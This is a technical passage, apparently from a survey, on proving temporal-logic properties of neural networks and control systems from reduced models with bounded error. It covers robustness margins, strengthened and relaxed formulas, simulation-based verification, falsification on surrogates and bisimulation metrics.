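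The difference matters when the reduced model has extra runs. Suppose the network always outputs 0, while the reduced model may output 0 forever or 2 forever. Every network trace has an exact match in the reduced model, so anything proved of all the reduced model's traces holds of the network. But "some run reaches 2" is true only of the reduced model. The reduced model also violates "always at most 1" by a margin of 1, even though the network satisfies it. A violation found in such a model may not occur in the network, but one can test it by running the network on the same inputs, as Khmelnitsky and colleagues do with the strings that their model checker finds.

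Fainekos and Pappas, in *MTL Robust Testing and Verification for LPV Systems*, use a model with extra runs to verify the nonlinear system

ẋ₁ = 0.05 sin²(x₂)x₁ − 2.5x₂,  ẋ₂ = 0.5x₁ − x₂

They replace sin²(x₂) with an unknown quantity p(t) that may vary between 0 and 1. Every run of the original system is also a run of the new one, with no error, but p can vary in ways that sin²(x₂) never does. They then fix p at 0.5 to get an ordinary linear system, which approximates the system with unknown p to a precision of 0.2125.

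The property requires x₂ to stay between −0.6 and 0.6 at all times, and both coordinates to stay between −0.4 and 0.4 from time 8 on. With L = 1, it is enough for the linear system to satisfy this with a margin above 0.2125, which means |x₂| stays below 0.3875 throughout and both coordinates stay below 0.1875 in absolute value from time 8 on. The linear system passed this check, which proves the property for the nonlinear system without requiring it to match the linear system's extra runs.

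### Class labels and the gap between scores

A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The label jumps from one class to another, so it has no useful Lipschitz constant, but the scores usually do change gradually. Let s₁, …, sₘ be the scores. Class c is the label exactly when it wins by a positive gap:

h(s) = s_c − max over j ≠ c of s_j > 0

If every score may be wrong by up to ε, the top score can fall by ε while the second-highest rises by ε. The gap between them can therefore shrink by 2ε, so L = 2. The network and the reduced model assign the same label whenever the reduced model's top two scores differ by more than 2ε.

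For ε = 0.05, the gap between the top two scores has to exceed 0.1. Suppose the reduced model's scores are 0.62, 0.55 and 0.10. The network's scores could be 0.57, 0.60 and 0.10, which gives a different label. If the reduced model's second score were 0.50 instead, the gap would be 0.12 and the network's label would have to match. For two probabilities that sum to 1, the rule requires the larger to exceed 0.5 + ε.

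The same gap applies to temporal formulas. For "the label is 'positive' at every step from 10 to 50", the reduced model's gap in favour of "positive" has to exceed 2ε at all of those steps. For "the label is 'positive' at some step up to 50", it is enough for the gap to exceed 2ε at one of those steps.

ε has to bound the same scores that the gap compares. A bound on the scores before a softmax, which turns them into probabilities, is not a bound on the probabilities themselves. If ε limits the Euclidean length of the error in the whole score vector, the required gap is √2 ε instead of 2ε, because two scores cannot both be wrong by the full ε. For a network that outputs only "accept" or "reject", one has to compare the number from which it computes the decision. If it accepts when this number is positive, the reduced model's number has to be more than ε away from zero.

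### How small the reduced model can be

A smaller reduced model is easier to verify but usually has a larger ε. Suppose a reduction to three coordinates has ε = 0.12 and satisfies a safety property with L = 1 by a margin of 0.1. This margin is too small to prove the network safe, but that is not evidence that the network is unsafe. If a reduction to five coordinates has ε = 0.04 and satisfies the property by a margin of 0.09, the margin is large enough for a proof.

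One can look for a suitable size by increasing the model's dimension until the margin exceeds Lε. The margin has to be recomputed each time because the model's trace changes with its dimension. If the margin settles near zero as ε shrinks, the system itself is close to violating the property, and adding dimensions may never lead to a proof.

### Verifying infinitely many runs with finitely many simulations

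The theorem also applies to two traces of the same system that start from different states. *Temporal logic verification using simulation* (Fainekos, Girard and Pappas, 2006) uses this to verify a system with infinitely many initial states from finitely many simulations. *Verification Using Simulation* (Girard and Pappas, 2006) had already used approximate bisimulation to draw conclusions about a whole system from finitely many runs.

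The method requires a bisimulation function V between the system and itself. At every step, the outputs of the runs from x and x′ then differ by at most V(x, x′). For a contracting network whose readout magnifies state differences by at most ℓ, one such function is V(x, x′) = ℓ‖x − x′‖.

Rajhans (2008), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Systems*, sets out the procedure, which goes as follows for predicates with L = 1:

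1. Choose a radius r and finitely many initial states x₁, …, xₙ such that every possible initial state x has V(x, xᵢ) ≤ r for at least one of them. Such a choice exists for every r > 0 if the set of initial states is compact, which in finitely many dimensions means closed and bounded.
2. Simulate the run from each xᵢ and compute its margin.
3. If every margin is above r, every run of the system satisfies the formula, because each run is within r of a simulated one.
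4. If some margin is negative, that simulated run is a violation.
5. Otherwise, cover the regions around the states with margins between 0 and r more finely, using a smaller radius, and repeat.

The procedure may not give an answer if it encounters a run with a margin of exactly 0. The simulations also have to be long enough to cover the formula's horizon.

Suppose the system in the decay example can start anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, and the formula is again "at most 0.5 by step 4". With V(x, x′) = |x − x′|, one simulation from 1 covers the interval with radius 0.1, but its margin is 0.0904, which is less than the radius. Simulations from 0.95 and 1.05 cover the interval with radius 0.05, and their margins are 0.1109 and 0.0699. Both are above 0.05, so all runs meet the deadline.

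A better V would have made the first simulation sufficient. Two runs that start 0.1 apart are only 0.041 apart at step 4, but V measures the largest difference over the whole run, which occurs at step 0.

If the simulated system is a reduced model with precision ε, the margins must exceed r + ε. For ε = 0.02 and r = 0.05, the run from 0.95 still passes, but the run from 1.05 has a margin just below the required 0.07. Replacing it with runs from 1.025 and 1.075, each with r = 0.025, gives margins of 0.0802 and 0.0597, both above the required 0.045. Refinement can make r arbitrarily small but does not change ε. With ε = 0.05, no number of simulations is enough, because the run from 1.1 has a margin of only 0.0494.

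Fainekos and Pappas combine the two kinds of error in this way for a model of an electrical transmission line. The circuit has ten state variables, and its capacitances are uncertain and may vary over time. Fainekos and Pappas instead simulate a circuit with fixed capacitances. The formula requires every voltage to stay between −2 and 2, and the voltage at the receiving end to be between 0.8 and 1.2 within three time units. Each of the five capacitor voltages may start anywhere between −α and α.

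| α | precision ε | simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1124 | 1 |
| 0.03 | 0.1150 | 1 |
| 0.06 | 0.1198 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 0.1281 | 1,057 |

All four proofs succeeded. Computing each ε took about 12 seconds on a 1.2 GHz laptop processor. The precision changes little from row to row, but it uses most of the margin. The receiving-end voltage may differ from 1 by up to 0.2, so an error of 0.1281 leaves only 0.0719 to cover the differences between initial states.

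The numbers of simulations fit a scheme that halves the range of each of the five initial voltages whenever the result is inconclusive. One round of halving splits a region into 2⁵ = 32 smaller ones, for a total of 1 + 32 = 33 simulations. A second round applied to all of them gives 1 + 32 + 1,024 = 1,057. The number of simulations therefore depends heavily on how many quantities are uncertain at the start. A system that satisfies the formula by a wide margin needs far fewer simulations, since larger regions are enough.

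Trained networks usually start from a fixed hidden state, and the variation comes from the inputs. V compares runs under identical inputs, so it does not cover this case. Incremental input-to-state stability also bounds the effect of changing the inputs, so one simulation can represent all input sequences close to the simulated one. A sequence of ten real-valued inputs has ten dimensions, so halving the spacing between simulated sequences multiplies their number by about 1,024. The method is practical when a few parameters determine the whole input sequence, such as the height and timing of a single pulse.

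## Properties near the threshold

Under the transfer theorem, the reduced model's margin for a property can prove that the network satisfies it, refute it or leave it undetermined. The property is undetermined when the margin is in the range from −Lε to Lε, called the undetermined band. In the decay example with ε = 0.05, "at most 0.5 by step 3" has a margin of −0.012, which is inside the band.

### Two networks with opposite verdicts

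The reduced model in that example is z(t+1) = 0.8z(t), starting at 1. Take two networks that each consist of a single linear unit, start at 1 and output their state:

- Network A: x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.01
- Network B: x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) − 0.01

Each has a one-step error of 0.01 and contracts by a factor of 0.8, so its output always stays within 0.05 of the reduced model's.

| step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
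| reduced model | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.512 |
| network A | 1 | 0.81 | 0.658 | 0.5364 |
| network B | 1 | 0.79 | 0.622 | 0.4876 |

Network B meets the deadline and network A misses it. A method that uses only the reduced model, the formula and ε receives the same input for both, so it must return the same verdict. "Proved" would be wrong for A, and "refuted" would be wrong for B. Telling the networks apart requires some further fact about them.

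At the ends of the band, whether a property transfers depends on whether it allows the threshold itself. If the margin is exactly 0.05, the network's output can reach 0.5 but not exceed it, so "at most 0.5" still holds but "below 0.5" may fail.

Verification tools that work with bounded errors often have the same third verdict, "inconclusive". The algorithm of Ishii, Yonezaki and Goldsztejn (2016), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis*, computes boxes that provably contain the state of a continuous system, and returns an inconclusive result if the boxes are too large to determine whether the formula holds. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2022), in *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic*, study formulas about signals known only through inexact sensors. They call a monitor conclusive if it answers "inconclusive" only when the readings fit both a trace that satisfies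 the formula and a trace that violates it. By that standard, the margin test is conclusive for the deadline at step 3, but not for every formula.

### True with no margin

The signal e^(−t) is positive at every time, so it satisfies "always y > 0", but its margin, the infimum of its values, is 0. For any ε > 0, the signal e^(−t) − ε stays within ε of e^(−t) and becomes negative once t exceeds ln(1/ε). Reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.000001 delays this from about t = 3 to about t = 13.8, so a more accurate reduced model postpones the possible violation but does not rule it out.

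Fainekos and Pappas use the same signal to warn that their logic cannot express what a signal does in the limit, and they recommend bounded time. On [0, T], the signal's smallest value is e^(−T), so "always[0,T] y > 0" transfers whenever T is below ln(1/ε). Increasing T by one unit requires an ε about 2.7 times smaller.

An error bound that shrinks with the signal would also be enough to guarantee positivity. If the network's output never differs from e^(−t) by more than half of e^(−t), it is always positive. Sometimes positivity is easy to prove directly on the network. For example, a unit that multiplies its state by 0.8 keeps a positive state positive.

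A requirement that the output equal an exact value never has a positive margin. For example, "the output eventually equals 0.5" uses the predicate −|y − 0.5| ≥ 0, whose left side is at most 0 for every output. Even if the reduced model satisfies this requirement, the transfer theorem cannot establish that the network does.

### Undetermined without need

The margin of an "or" can understate the distance to a violation, so the test is sometimes more conservative than necessary. For example, "always (y ≥ 0 or y < 0)" is true of every trace, but the "or" has a margin of only |y| at each step. With ε = 0.05, the test therefore returns "undetermined" if the reduced model's output ever comes within 0.05 of zero.

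Nobody would verify this formula for its own sake, but requirements that distinguish cases can run into the same problem. Suppose that y₂ must be at least 0.5 when y₁ ≥ 0, and at least 0.4 when y₁ < 0. There are two natural ways to write this:

- (y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0.5) or (y₁ < 0 and y₂ ≥ 0.4)
- (y₁ ≥ 0 → y₂ ≥ 0.5) and (y₁ < 0 → y₂ ≥ 0.4)

The two formulas are logically equivalent, but at y₁ = 0.01 and y₂ = 0.9 the first has a margin of 0.01 and the second a margin of 0.4. With ε = 0.05, only the second formula leads to a proof, because its margin exceeds ε.

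When a trace satisfies a formula built only from "and" and "always", its margin, measured as a signed distance, is exact. If that margin is below ε, some trace within ε violates the formula, so we cannot assume that the property transfers.

One can also check directly, without using a margin, whether any trace within ε of the reduced model's trace violates the formula. Finkbeiner and colleagues do the equivalent for sensor readings. They write the unknown true values, the error limits and the formula as one system of linear constraints joined by "and", "or" and "not", and pass it to a solver. The formula is proved if the solver finds no violating trace and refuted if it finds no satisfying trace. They prove the method is conclusive for formulas with bounded time windows and linear predicates.

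Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that the exact problem is NP-complete, whereas checking a formula on a known trace takes polynomial time. Their proof replaces each variable of a propositional formula with the condition that a signal is positive, and sets the reading of that signal to exactly 0, so the error alone determines whether the condition is true. Finding a trace that satisfies the temporal formula is therefore as hard as finding an assignment that satisfies the propositional one. They add that such uninformative readings are unlikely in practice. A standard solver solved one of their small examples in 9.4 milliseconds.

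### Knowing more than ε

The precision ε limits the error at each step but does not constrain how errors at different steps are related. Suppose the network's output must stay between 0 and 1, and the reduced model emits 1.02 at one step and −0.03 at another. With ε = 0.05, the network's output could be 0.02 lower at the first step and 0.03 higher at the second, which would keep it within the range, so the verdict is undetermined. If the only error is a constant offset, caused by a slightly wrong bias in the reduced model's readout, then the network certainly violates the requirement, because no single offset can bring both outputs into the range.

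Finkbeiner and colleagues use this kind of reasoning for sensors whose error combines a fixed unknown offset with independent noise. They also use knowledge of the dynamics. In one example, a two-dimensional state turns by 45 degrees at each step, apart from a disturbance of up to 0.1 in the coordinate y, and y must be at least 0.2 at five consecutive steps. The sensor gives readings only at the first and last steps, and each reading's error margin includes both allowed and forbidden values. The requirement must still be violated, because four turns reverse the state, so if y is at least 0.2 at the first step, it can be at most about 0.04 at the fifth.

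### Ways out of the band

A finer reduced model shrinks the band. Let ρ be the network's margin. The reduced model's margin is within Lε of ρ, so its absolute value is at least |ρ| − Lε. This exceeds Lε when Lε < |ρ|/2, so a small enough ε settles every case except ρ = 0. Network B has a margin of 0.0124, so any reduced model with ε below 0.0062 is certain to give the right verdict. In practice, nobody knows ρ in advance, and a finer model is harder to verify.

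**A tighter error bound on the critical stretch** can settle some properties without changing the reduced model. In the decay example, the error bound of 0.05 holds for all time, but the error accumulated by step 3 is at most 0.01 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64) = 0.0244. The requirement "at most 0.55 by step 3" has a margin of 0.038, which is too small for a proof with ε = 0.05 but large enough with 0.0244. The tighter bound doesn't help with the threshold of 0.5, because networks A and B differ from the reduced model by exactly 0.0244 at step 3.

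To apply this, one has to find the steps that determine the margin. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) defines the critical time of a run as the time at which a change in the signal changes the margin. Its example is a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. In one run, the car's highest speed in that window is 119.6, reached at 20 seconds, which leaves a margin of 0.42. If a reduced model produced this run, its speed error at 20 seconds would have to be below 0.42 to guarantee that the full model also stays within the limit. Earlier, while the car is still at 100, an error of 19 would still leave it under the limit.

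The bound can also vary by region. In a benchmark in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025), the input is a starting state and the outputs are the later states of the run. The method certified the required closeness on 99.03% of the domain and found 29 violations, all from two starting states, because the error in a single run showed up at many steps. Runs that start in the certified region can use the small ε, and the others need a larger one or a separate check. This requires extra analysis and a proof that the runs using the smaller bound stay where it is valid.

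A stricter design requirement moves the system away from the threshold. If designers must bring the reduced model's output below 0.45 by step 3, a precision of 0.05 is enough to guarantee that the network's output is below 0.5 by then. A decay factor of 0.75 would achieve this, since 0.75³ ≈ 0.42. But designers then have to retrain the network and recompute both the reduced model and ε. The stricter requirement also rejects networks like B, which meet the actual requirement.

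Checking the original network directly requires no error bound. For a single doubtful input sequence, one run of the network is enough to compute the margin. This takes little computation but settles only that run. If a whole range of inputs is in doubt, one has to verify the network over that range, which is the work the reduced model was supposed to save. Xiang and Shao had to do this for the nine collision-avoidance networks that their method left undecided.

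### Counterexamples found on surrogates

Direct checks are standard in falsification, the search for an input that makes a system violate its specification. Simulating the real system can be slow, so several tools search on a surrogate, a reduced model learned from recorded runs. These surrogates usually have no proven ε, so even a large violation on the surrogate might not occur on the real system. With a proven ε, a violation by more than Lε would not need to be rechecked on the real system, provided the system has a run matching the surrogate's.

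Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, train a feedforward network to predict a system's state from the initial state, the input and the time. They search this network for a violation and simulate each candidate on the original model. If the original doesn't violate the specification, they exclude the candidate as spurious and search again. Using an adversarial attack algorithm for the search, they falsified 14 of 37 specifications. For seven of the 14, the successful runs produced no spurious candidates. For one oscillator specification, they discarded up to five spurious candidates before finding a real violation with the adversarial attack, and up to nine with a verification tool.

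The car's speed limit was among the harder cases, and each search method succeeded in one of ten attempts. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues show that with the throttle fully open throughout, the car reaches only 120.2 within the 20 seconds, so the margin is −0.21. A surrogate may be unreliable here because a speed error of 0.3 could put this run on either side of the limit.

Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, use spurious candidates to improve the surrogate. They train a neural network to predict how fast the state changes, convert it into explicit formulas, and compute the input that minimizes a smoothed version of the margin. They then test this input on the real system, here a simulated magnet that a neural network keeps floating above a coil. If the system satisfies the specification after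 all, they add the run to the training data and repeat the process.

In one plotted run, the optimizer predicted a margin of −2.13 and the system's margin was −2.014. This gap of about 0.12 hardly matters for such a deep violation, but it could reverse the verdict on a violation of 0.1. Some of the gap may come from the coarse smoothing. At the setting used, the smoothed minimum of ten numbers can be too low by up to log(10)/2 ≈ 1.15. In one of the six runs plotted for comparison, the candidate did not violate the specification on the real system. The method falsified two specifications in all ten repetitions, with an average of 3.0 and 2.4 experiments on the system respectively, and a third specification in six of ten. When it needed more than one round, it was usually because the optimizer had failed to converge, rather than because the candidate was spurious.

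Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues avoid spurious candidates by not using a surrogate. A large language model proposes each input, and the simulator runs that input on the system itself. Their method needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools on 14 of 21 specifications.

Rerunning candidates on the system removes false alarms but does not find violations that are absent from the surrogate. For example, if an input has a margin of 0.03 on the surrogate and −0.01 on the system, a search for negative margins on the surrogate will miss it. When ε is known, one should therefore run the system on every input whose surrogate margin is at most Lε, even if that margin is positive. When ε is unknown, a search of the surrogate that finds no violations does not rule out violations in the system.

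## Strengthened formulas and the logics that are preserved

The margin test requires a number, but many model checkers return only yes or no. With such a tool, one can instead shrink by ε every region in which the formula requires the output to lie, and check the new formula on the reduced model. If it holds there, the original formula holds of the network. In the decay example with ε = 0.05, "at most 0.5 by step 4" becomes "at most 0.45 by step 4". The reduced model's output at step 4 is 0.4096, so it satisfies the stricter formula, and the network therefore satisfies the original one.

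### Shrinking the required regions

Zhang, Zhu and Yang (2012), in *Linear time logic control of linear systems with disturbances*, define the strengthened version of a predicate p as the condition that every output within ε of the current one satisfies p. The strengthened version of "not p" is the condition that every output within ε of the current one violates p. Before strengthening a formula, one rewrites it so that "not" stands only in front of predicates. For example, "not always p" becomes "eventually not p". The other operators stay as they are.

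To see why this is sound, suppose the reduced model's trace ŷ satisfies the strengthened formula. The network's output y(t) is within ε of ŷ(t) at every step, so y satisfies each original predicate wherever ŷ satisfies the strengthened version, and perhaps at other steps too. Because the formula contains no negation, making a predicate true at more steps cannot make the whole formula false, so y satisfies the original formula.

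If the reduced model violates a relaxed formula, whose regions are larger by ε, then the network violates the original formula. Yes-or-no checks of the strengthened and relaxed formulas therefore give the same three verdicts as the margin (satisfied, violated or undetermined). For the deadline at step 2, the reduced model's output is 0.64, above the relaxed limit of 0.55, so the network misses the deadline. At step 3 the output is 0.512, between the strengthened limit of 0.45 and the relaxed limit, so the verdict is undetermined.

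If the reduced model is a finite automaton, only its labels change. One labels each state with the strengthened predicates its output satisfies, then runs an ordinary model checker.

### Comparison with the margin test

The two methods agree when each predicate compares one output with a constant and all predicates share the same ε. Strengthening c − y ≥ 0 gives c − ε − y ≥ 0, which lowers the predicate's value by exactly ε. Lowering every number in a set by ε also lowers the set's minimum, maximum, infimum and supremum by ε. The strengthened formula's margin is therefore ρ − ε, which is positive exactly when ρ > ε.

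The methods can differ only when ρ = ε. If ε = 0.05, the reduced model's output peaks at 1.15, and the limit is 1.2, then the margin ρ is also 0.05 and the transfer theorem is inconclusive. But the reduced model's output satisfies the strengthened condition "at most 1.15", so the network's output stays at or below 1.2.

For other predicates, shrinking the region removes the need to choose a good function h. "The output is between −3 and 3" becomes "between −2.95 and 2.95", whether h(y) is 9 − y² or 3 − |y|. An output of 2.94 passes, although it failed the margin test for the squared form. If the region is hard to shrink exactly, replacing h(y) ≥ 0 by h(y) ≥ Lε is also sound, but it may shrink the region more than necessary. With L = 8, the squared form allows outputs only up to about 2.93.

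Strengthening also has an advantage over the margin test when outputs have different errors. Suppose y₁ must stay at or below 1 and y₂ at or below 5. The reduced model is accurate to 0.01 in y₁ but only to 0.2 in y₂, and its outputs peak at 0.95 and 4.5. The margin is min(0.05, 0.5) = 0.05, which is too small for a common ε of 0.2. Strengthening each limit by its own error gives 0.99 and 4.8, and the reduced model satisfies both. The margin test can match this if each predicate is first divided by the error in its output. The margins are then 5 and 2.5, which both exceed the required 1.

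Strengthening also works for errors that change over time. In the decay example, "always at most 1.02" has its smallest margin, 0.02, at step 0. Both systems start from the same value, so the error at step 0 is zero and the limit can stay at 1.02. At later steps the strengthened limit never falls below 0.97 and the reduced model's output is at most 0.8, so the network satisfies the formula.

### Which way to move a threshold

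Suppose the output is a temperature T, ε is 2, and the requirement is "whenever the temperature exceeds 80, it falls below 60 within 10 steps":

always (T > 80 → eventually[0,10] T < 60)

One might expect a stricter formula to have more extreme numbers, 82 and 58. This is right for the 58 but wrong for the 82. Written with "or" instead of an implication, the requirement is

always (T ≤ 80 or eventually[0,10] T < 60)

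Shrinking both regions by 2 gives T ≤ 78 and T < 58. As an implication, the strengthened formula is

always (T > 78 → eventually[0,10] T < 58)

The trigger has to be lowered to 78 because the network may already be above 80 when the reduced model is only just above 78. The ten-step window stays the same because ε does not cover timing errors.

Raising the trigger to 82 is unsound. Suppose the reduced model's temperature stays at 81 forever. It satisfies the formula without any cooling because it never exceeds 82, but a network that matches it exactly stays above 80 forever and violates the requirement. Leaving the trigger at 80 is also unsound, because the reduced model could stay at 79 while the network stays at 81. With the trigger at 78, both reduced models fail the check.

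A reduced model that produces the temperatures 70, 79, 74, 65, 57 and then stays at 57 satisfies the strengthened formula. The network may reach 81 at step 1, but by step 4 it is at most 59.

The threshold 82 belongs in the relaxed formula, always (T > 82 → eventually[0,10] T < 62). If the reduced model reaches 83 and then stays at or above 62 for ten steps, the network has exceeded 80 without falling below 60 within those ten steps.

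Zhang and Zhu's general rule is that if φ is the strict formula in a pair and γ the loose one, then "not γ" is strict and "not φ" is loose. Each negation therefore reverses the direction in which a threshold moves, and the left side of an implication counts as a negation. The minus signs in the margin account for this reversal. For the reduced model that stays at 81, the margin is max(80 − 81, 60 − 81) = −1, which is inside the undetermined band.

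### Looser formulas under control

One can also leave the formula unchanged on the reduced model and weaken the conclusion about the original system. Zhang and Zhu do this for propositions of the form "the output equals p" for a particular value p. They translate each one to "the output is within ε of p" and keep "and", "or", "next" and "until" the same.

For thresholds, strengthening and relaxing are equivalent, since relaxing "at most 0.45" by 0.05 gives "at most 0.5". But relaxing also works for requirements that strengthening makes impossible to satisfy. No output satisfies the strengthened version of "the output equals 0.5", because every output has values within ε of it that differ from 0.5. If the reduced model reaches exactly 0.5, the network must still come within ε of 0.5, which is what the relaxed formula requires.

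Zhang and Zhu study systems in which a controller chooses some of the inputs and a disturbance determines the others. A strategy chooses the control input based on the states visited so far, and it enforces a formula if every resulting run satisfies the formula, whatever the disturbance does. Zhang and Zhu prove that if a strategy enforces φ on a finite abstraction, some strategy enforces the relaxed φ on the original system, sampled at regular times.

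The proof needs a relation under which every control input in the abstraction has a matching control input in the original system. Two inputs match if, for every disturbance in the original system, some disturbance in the abstraction leads the two systems to related states. The controller of the original system can then follow a related run of the abstraction and apply inputs that match the strategy's choices. This matches every finite part of a run, and the proof extends the match to infinite runs with König's lemma, which states that an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each node has an infinite path. Zhang and Zhu prove that a suitable strategy exists and leave its construction for future work.

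Some change to the formula is necessary. For linear systems without disturbances and exact bisimulation, Tabuada and Pappas had shown that a controller for a formula exists for the system exactly when one exists for the abstraction. Zhang and colleagues show that this fails in both directions for approximate abstractions of systems with disturbances:

- The formula requires the system to start in a small region that lies between the abstraction's grid points. The original system can start there, but the abstraction has no state in the region.
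- The formula requires the state to stay in one region until it is in another. A control input achieves this in the abstraction, but no run of the original system satisfies the formula under any control.

So a system and its approximate abstraction need not share LTL properties, even when the abstraction is as precise as its definition promises.

Liu and Ozay, in *Abstraction, Discretization, and Robustness in Temporal Logic Control of Dynamical Systems* (2014), build robustness margins into the abstract model by adding transitions that cover what imperfect measurements, unmodelled dynamics or motion between samples could cause. For example, if the measurement error is as large as the spacing between abstract states, a transition to one state must be accompanied by transitions to its neighbours. A controller that works under all these transitions also works on the original system. The drawback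 is a less predictable abstraction, for which a controller may not exist, or a weaker guarantee for the original system.

### When "next" is lost

A discrete model can jump over a region that a continuous system has to cross. Suppose the formula is "y < 1 until y > 2", and the abstraction outputs 0 and then 3. This sequence satisfies the formula, but a continuous run from 0 to 3 passes through 1.5, where neither condition holds.

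Zhang and colleagues handle this by strengthening the formula twice. They shrink the regions by δ to cover the time between samples, and by a further ε to cover the abstraction's error, where δ is the furthest the state can move from its last sampled value before the next sample. In the example, the state moves by up to 3, so "y < 1" becomes at least as strict as "y < −2". The abstraction's first output violates this condition, so the abstraction no longer yields a false proof.

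Their condition for achieving precision ε has the same form as the error accumulation formula. Let λ be the largest factor by which one sampling interval can magnify a difference between states. If the grid spacing is a for states and b for inputs, the condition is

λε + b + a/2 < ε

With λ = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, b + a/2 must be below 0.01. For the stable systems studied, a long enough sampling interval makes λ small and permits a coarser grid. But the state can also move further between samples, which increases δ, so the best interval balances these two effects.

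Their logic is LTL without "next", because continuous time has no next moment. On the sampled system, "next φ" means that φ holds one sampling interval later, so its meaning changes with the interval. The same problem arises if a reduced model takes one step for every five steps of the network. "Next y ≥ 0.9" on the reduced model then refers to the network five steps later.

A logic with time limits can still express "next" after that operator is removed. In discrete time, eventually[1,1] φ means the same as "next φ", so every time window has to be converted to the network's steps. LTL formulas without "next" avoid this problem because repeating a state finitely many times does not change their truth value. For example, each such formula has the same truth value on 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, … as on 0, 1, 1, ….

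The skipped steps still require extra strengthening. If the network's output moves by at most 0.03 during them and ε = 0.05, the reduced model must stay at or below 1.12 to guarantee "always at most 1.2" for the network. When the two systems move together step by step, as in the definition of approximate bisimulation, "next" transfers like any other operator, because its margin at step t is the margin at step t + 1 of the formula it applies to.

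### Statements about what remains possible

LTL, MTL and STL describe individual traces. Branching-time logics also describe the choices open to a system, with operators such as "for every possible next state" and "for some possible next state". De Alfaro, Faella and Stoelinga study both kinds of logic in *Linear and Branching System Metrics*, using formulas with numerical values. A basic formula gives the distance between an output and a constant, and "and" and "or" work as they do for margins. For branching time they use a quantitative version of the μ-calculus, a logic that describes whole runs by repeating statements about single steps.

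They prove the following bounds on how much the value of a formula can differ between two systems:

| Kind of formula | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|
| linear-time | trace distance |
| any branching-time formula | bisimulation distance |
| branching-time without "for some next state" | simulation distance, in one direction |

In the last row, if the reduced model approximately simulates the network, the network's value is at least the reduced model's value minus the simulation distance. The network's value may be much higher if the reduced model has extra runs.

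If every state has finitely many successors, these bounds cannot be improved. For the trace distance, the proof takes a run of one system that the other matches poorly and constructs formulas that measure how far a trace differs from that run. With infinitely many successors, the bounds may not be the best possible. For example, suppose one system produces every sequence of zeros and ones that starts with 0, and another produces all of these except one irregular sequence. Their trace distance is 1, but no formula of the linear-time logic distinguishes them.

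For finite systems, the branching distances take polynomial time to compute, but computing the trace distance is PSPACE-complete and so generally impractical for large systems. The bisimulation distance can therefore be useful even for linear-time formulas, as an upper bound on the trace distance that is easier to compute.

A branching-time formula needs matching in both directions when it combines a claim about all runs with a claim that some run exists, as in "Whenever the output is 1, the system can still reach 4." The reduced model must match the network's moves for the "whenever" part, and the network must match the reduced model's moves for the "can still reach" part.

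Two separate simulations, one in each direction, are not enough to preserve the formula. The late-choice system goes from 0 to 1 and then to 2 or 4. Suppose a second system has the same states and moves, plus a move from 0 to another state with output 1 that leads only to 2. Each system simulates the other with no error, because the second contains the first and the extra state adds no new sequence of outputs. But the formula is true of the first system and false of the second. Their bisimulation distance is 2, because a bisimulation would have to match the extra state, which can move only to 2, with a state that can move to 4.

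If a network has a fixed initial state and exactly one next state for each input, its future behavior depends only on the inputs still to come. If the reduced model also has these properties, each system matches the other's moves by taking the same inputs, so a bound on the output error under equal inputs covers both directions of the bisimulation. In the three-bit memory, for example, one can prove "whatever pulses have arrived, further pulses can bring the first output to 0.9 or more" by proving the same statement for the reduced model with the threshold raised to 0.9 + ε.

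Zhang and Zhu prove a converse for systems with finitely many choices at each state. Two states are related with precision ε exactly when, for every strict and loose pair of formulas, each state satisfies the loose formula whenever the other satisfies the strict one. The usual criterion, that both states satisfy the same formulas, cannot characterize approximate bisimilarity because it defines a transitive relation and approximate bisimilarity is not transitive.

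De Alfaro and his co-authors also define discounted distances, which multiply a difference at step t by αᵗ for some α of at most 1 and can stay small when ordinary distances do not. For the reduced model that drifts by 0.001 per step from a stored value, the discounted distance with α = 0.9 is only about 0.0035. This bounds the values of formulas that use the same discount, but anything that happens after a hundred steps has almost no effect on those values. *Generalized Quantitative Analysis of Metric Transition Systems* extends the framework to other distances, including long-run averages.

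### Comparing two runs

Some requirements compare two runs of the same network, such as "if the pulse height changes from 1 to 1.1, the output never changes by more than 0.3". No STL formula about a single run can express this, but the transfer theorem applies if one combines the two runs into one trace with outputs y and y′ and uses the predicate 0.3 − |y − y′| ≥ 0.

The two runs' errors may have opposite signs, as with the difference between outputs at two steps, so L is 2. With ε = 0.05, the reduced model's two runs must stay within 0.2 of each other. If its outputs at some step are 0.5 and 0.68, the network's could be 0.45 and 0.73, which are 0.28 apart. De Alfaro and his co-authors prove that the trace distance between two states of one system likewise changes by at most 2ε when the outputs of all states change by up to ε.

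The factor of 2 arises because both runs are approximate. Comparing the network's output with a fixed reference signal requires a margin of only ε. If the reduced model's error is a constant offset, it cancels when one run is subtracted from the other, so comparing the two runs requires no margin.

A requirement about every pair of runs needs only the reduced model to match each network run. The requirement "for every run there is another run, under different inputs, that stays within 0.3 of it" needs matching in both directions. The reduced model must match the network's run, and the network must then match the second run that the proof gives for the reduced model.

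## Liveness properties

Liveness properties transfer under the same conditions as other properties, because the proof of the transfer theorem compares infima and suprema over sets of times that may be infinite. If the outputs of the network and the reduced model stay within ε of each other at every step of an infinite run, and the reduced model satisfies a formula with a margin above Lε, the network satisfies that formula too. This includes formulas with "eventually", "infinitely often" and "eventually always". In practice, the error bound may cover only finitely many steps, or the property may not allow a margin above Lε.

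### Margins without a deadline

For a predicate h(y) ≥ 0, the recursive definition gives these margins at time 0:

- **Eventually:** the supremum of h(y(t)) over all t.
- **Infinitely often**, or "always eventually": the limit superior of h(y(t)), which is the infimum over t of the supremum from t onwards.
- **Eventually always:** the limit inferior of h(y(t)), which is the supremum over t of the infimum from t onwards.

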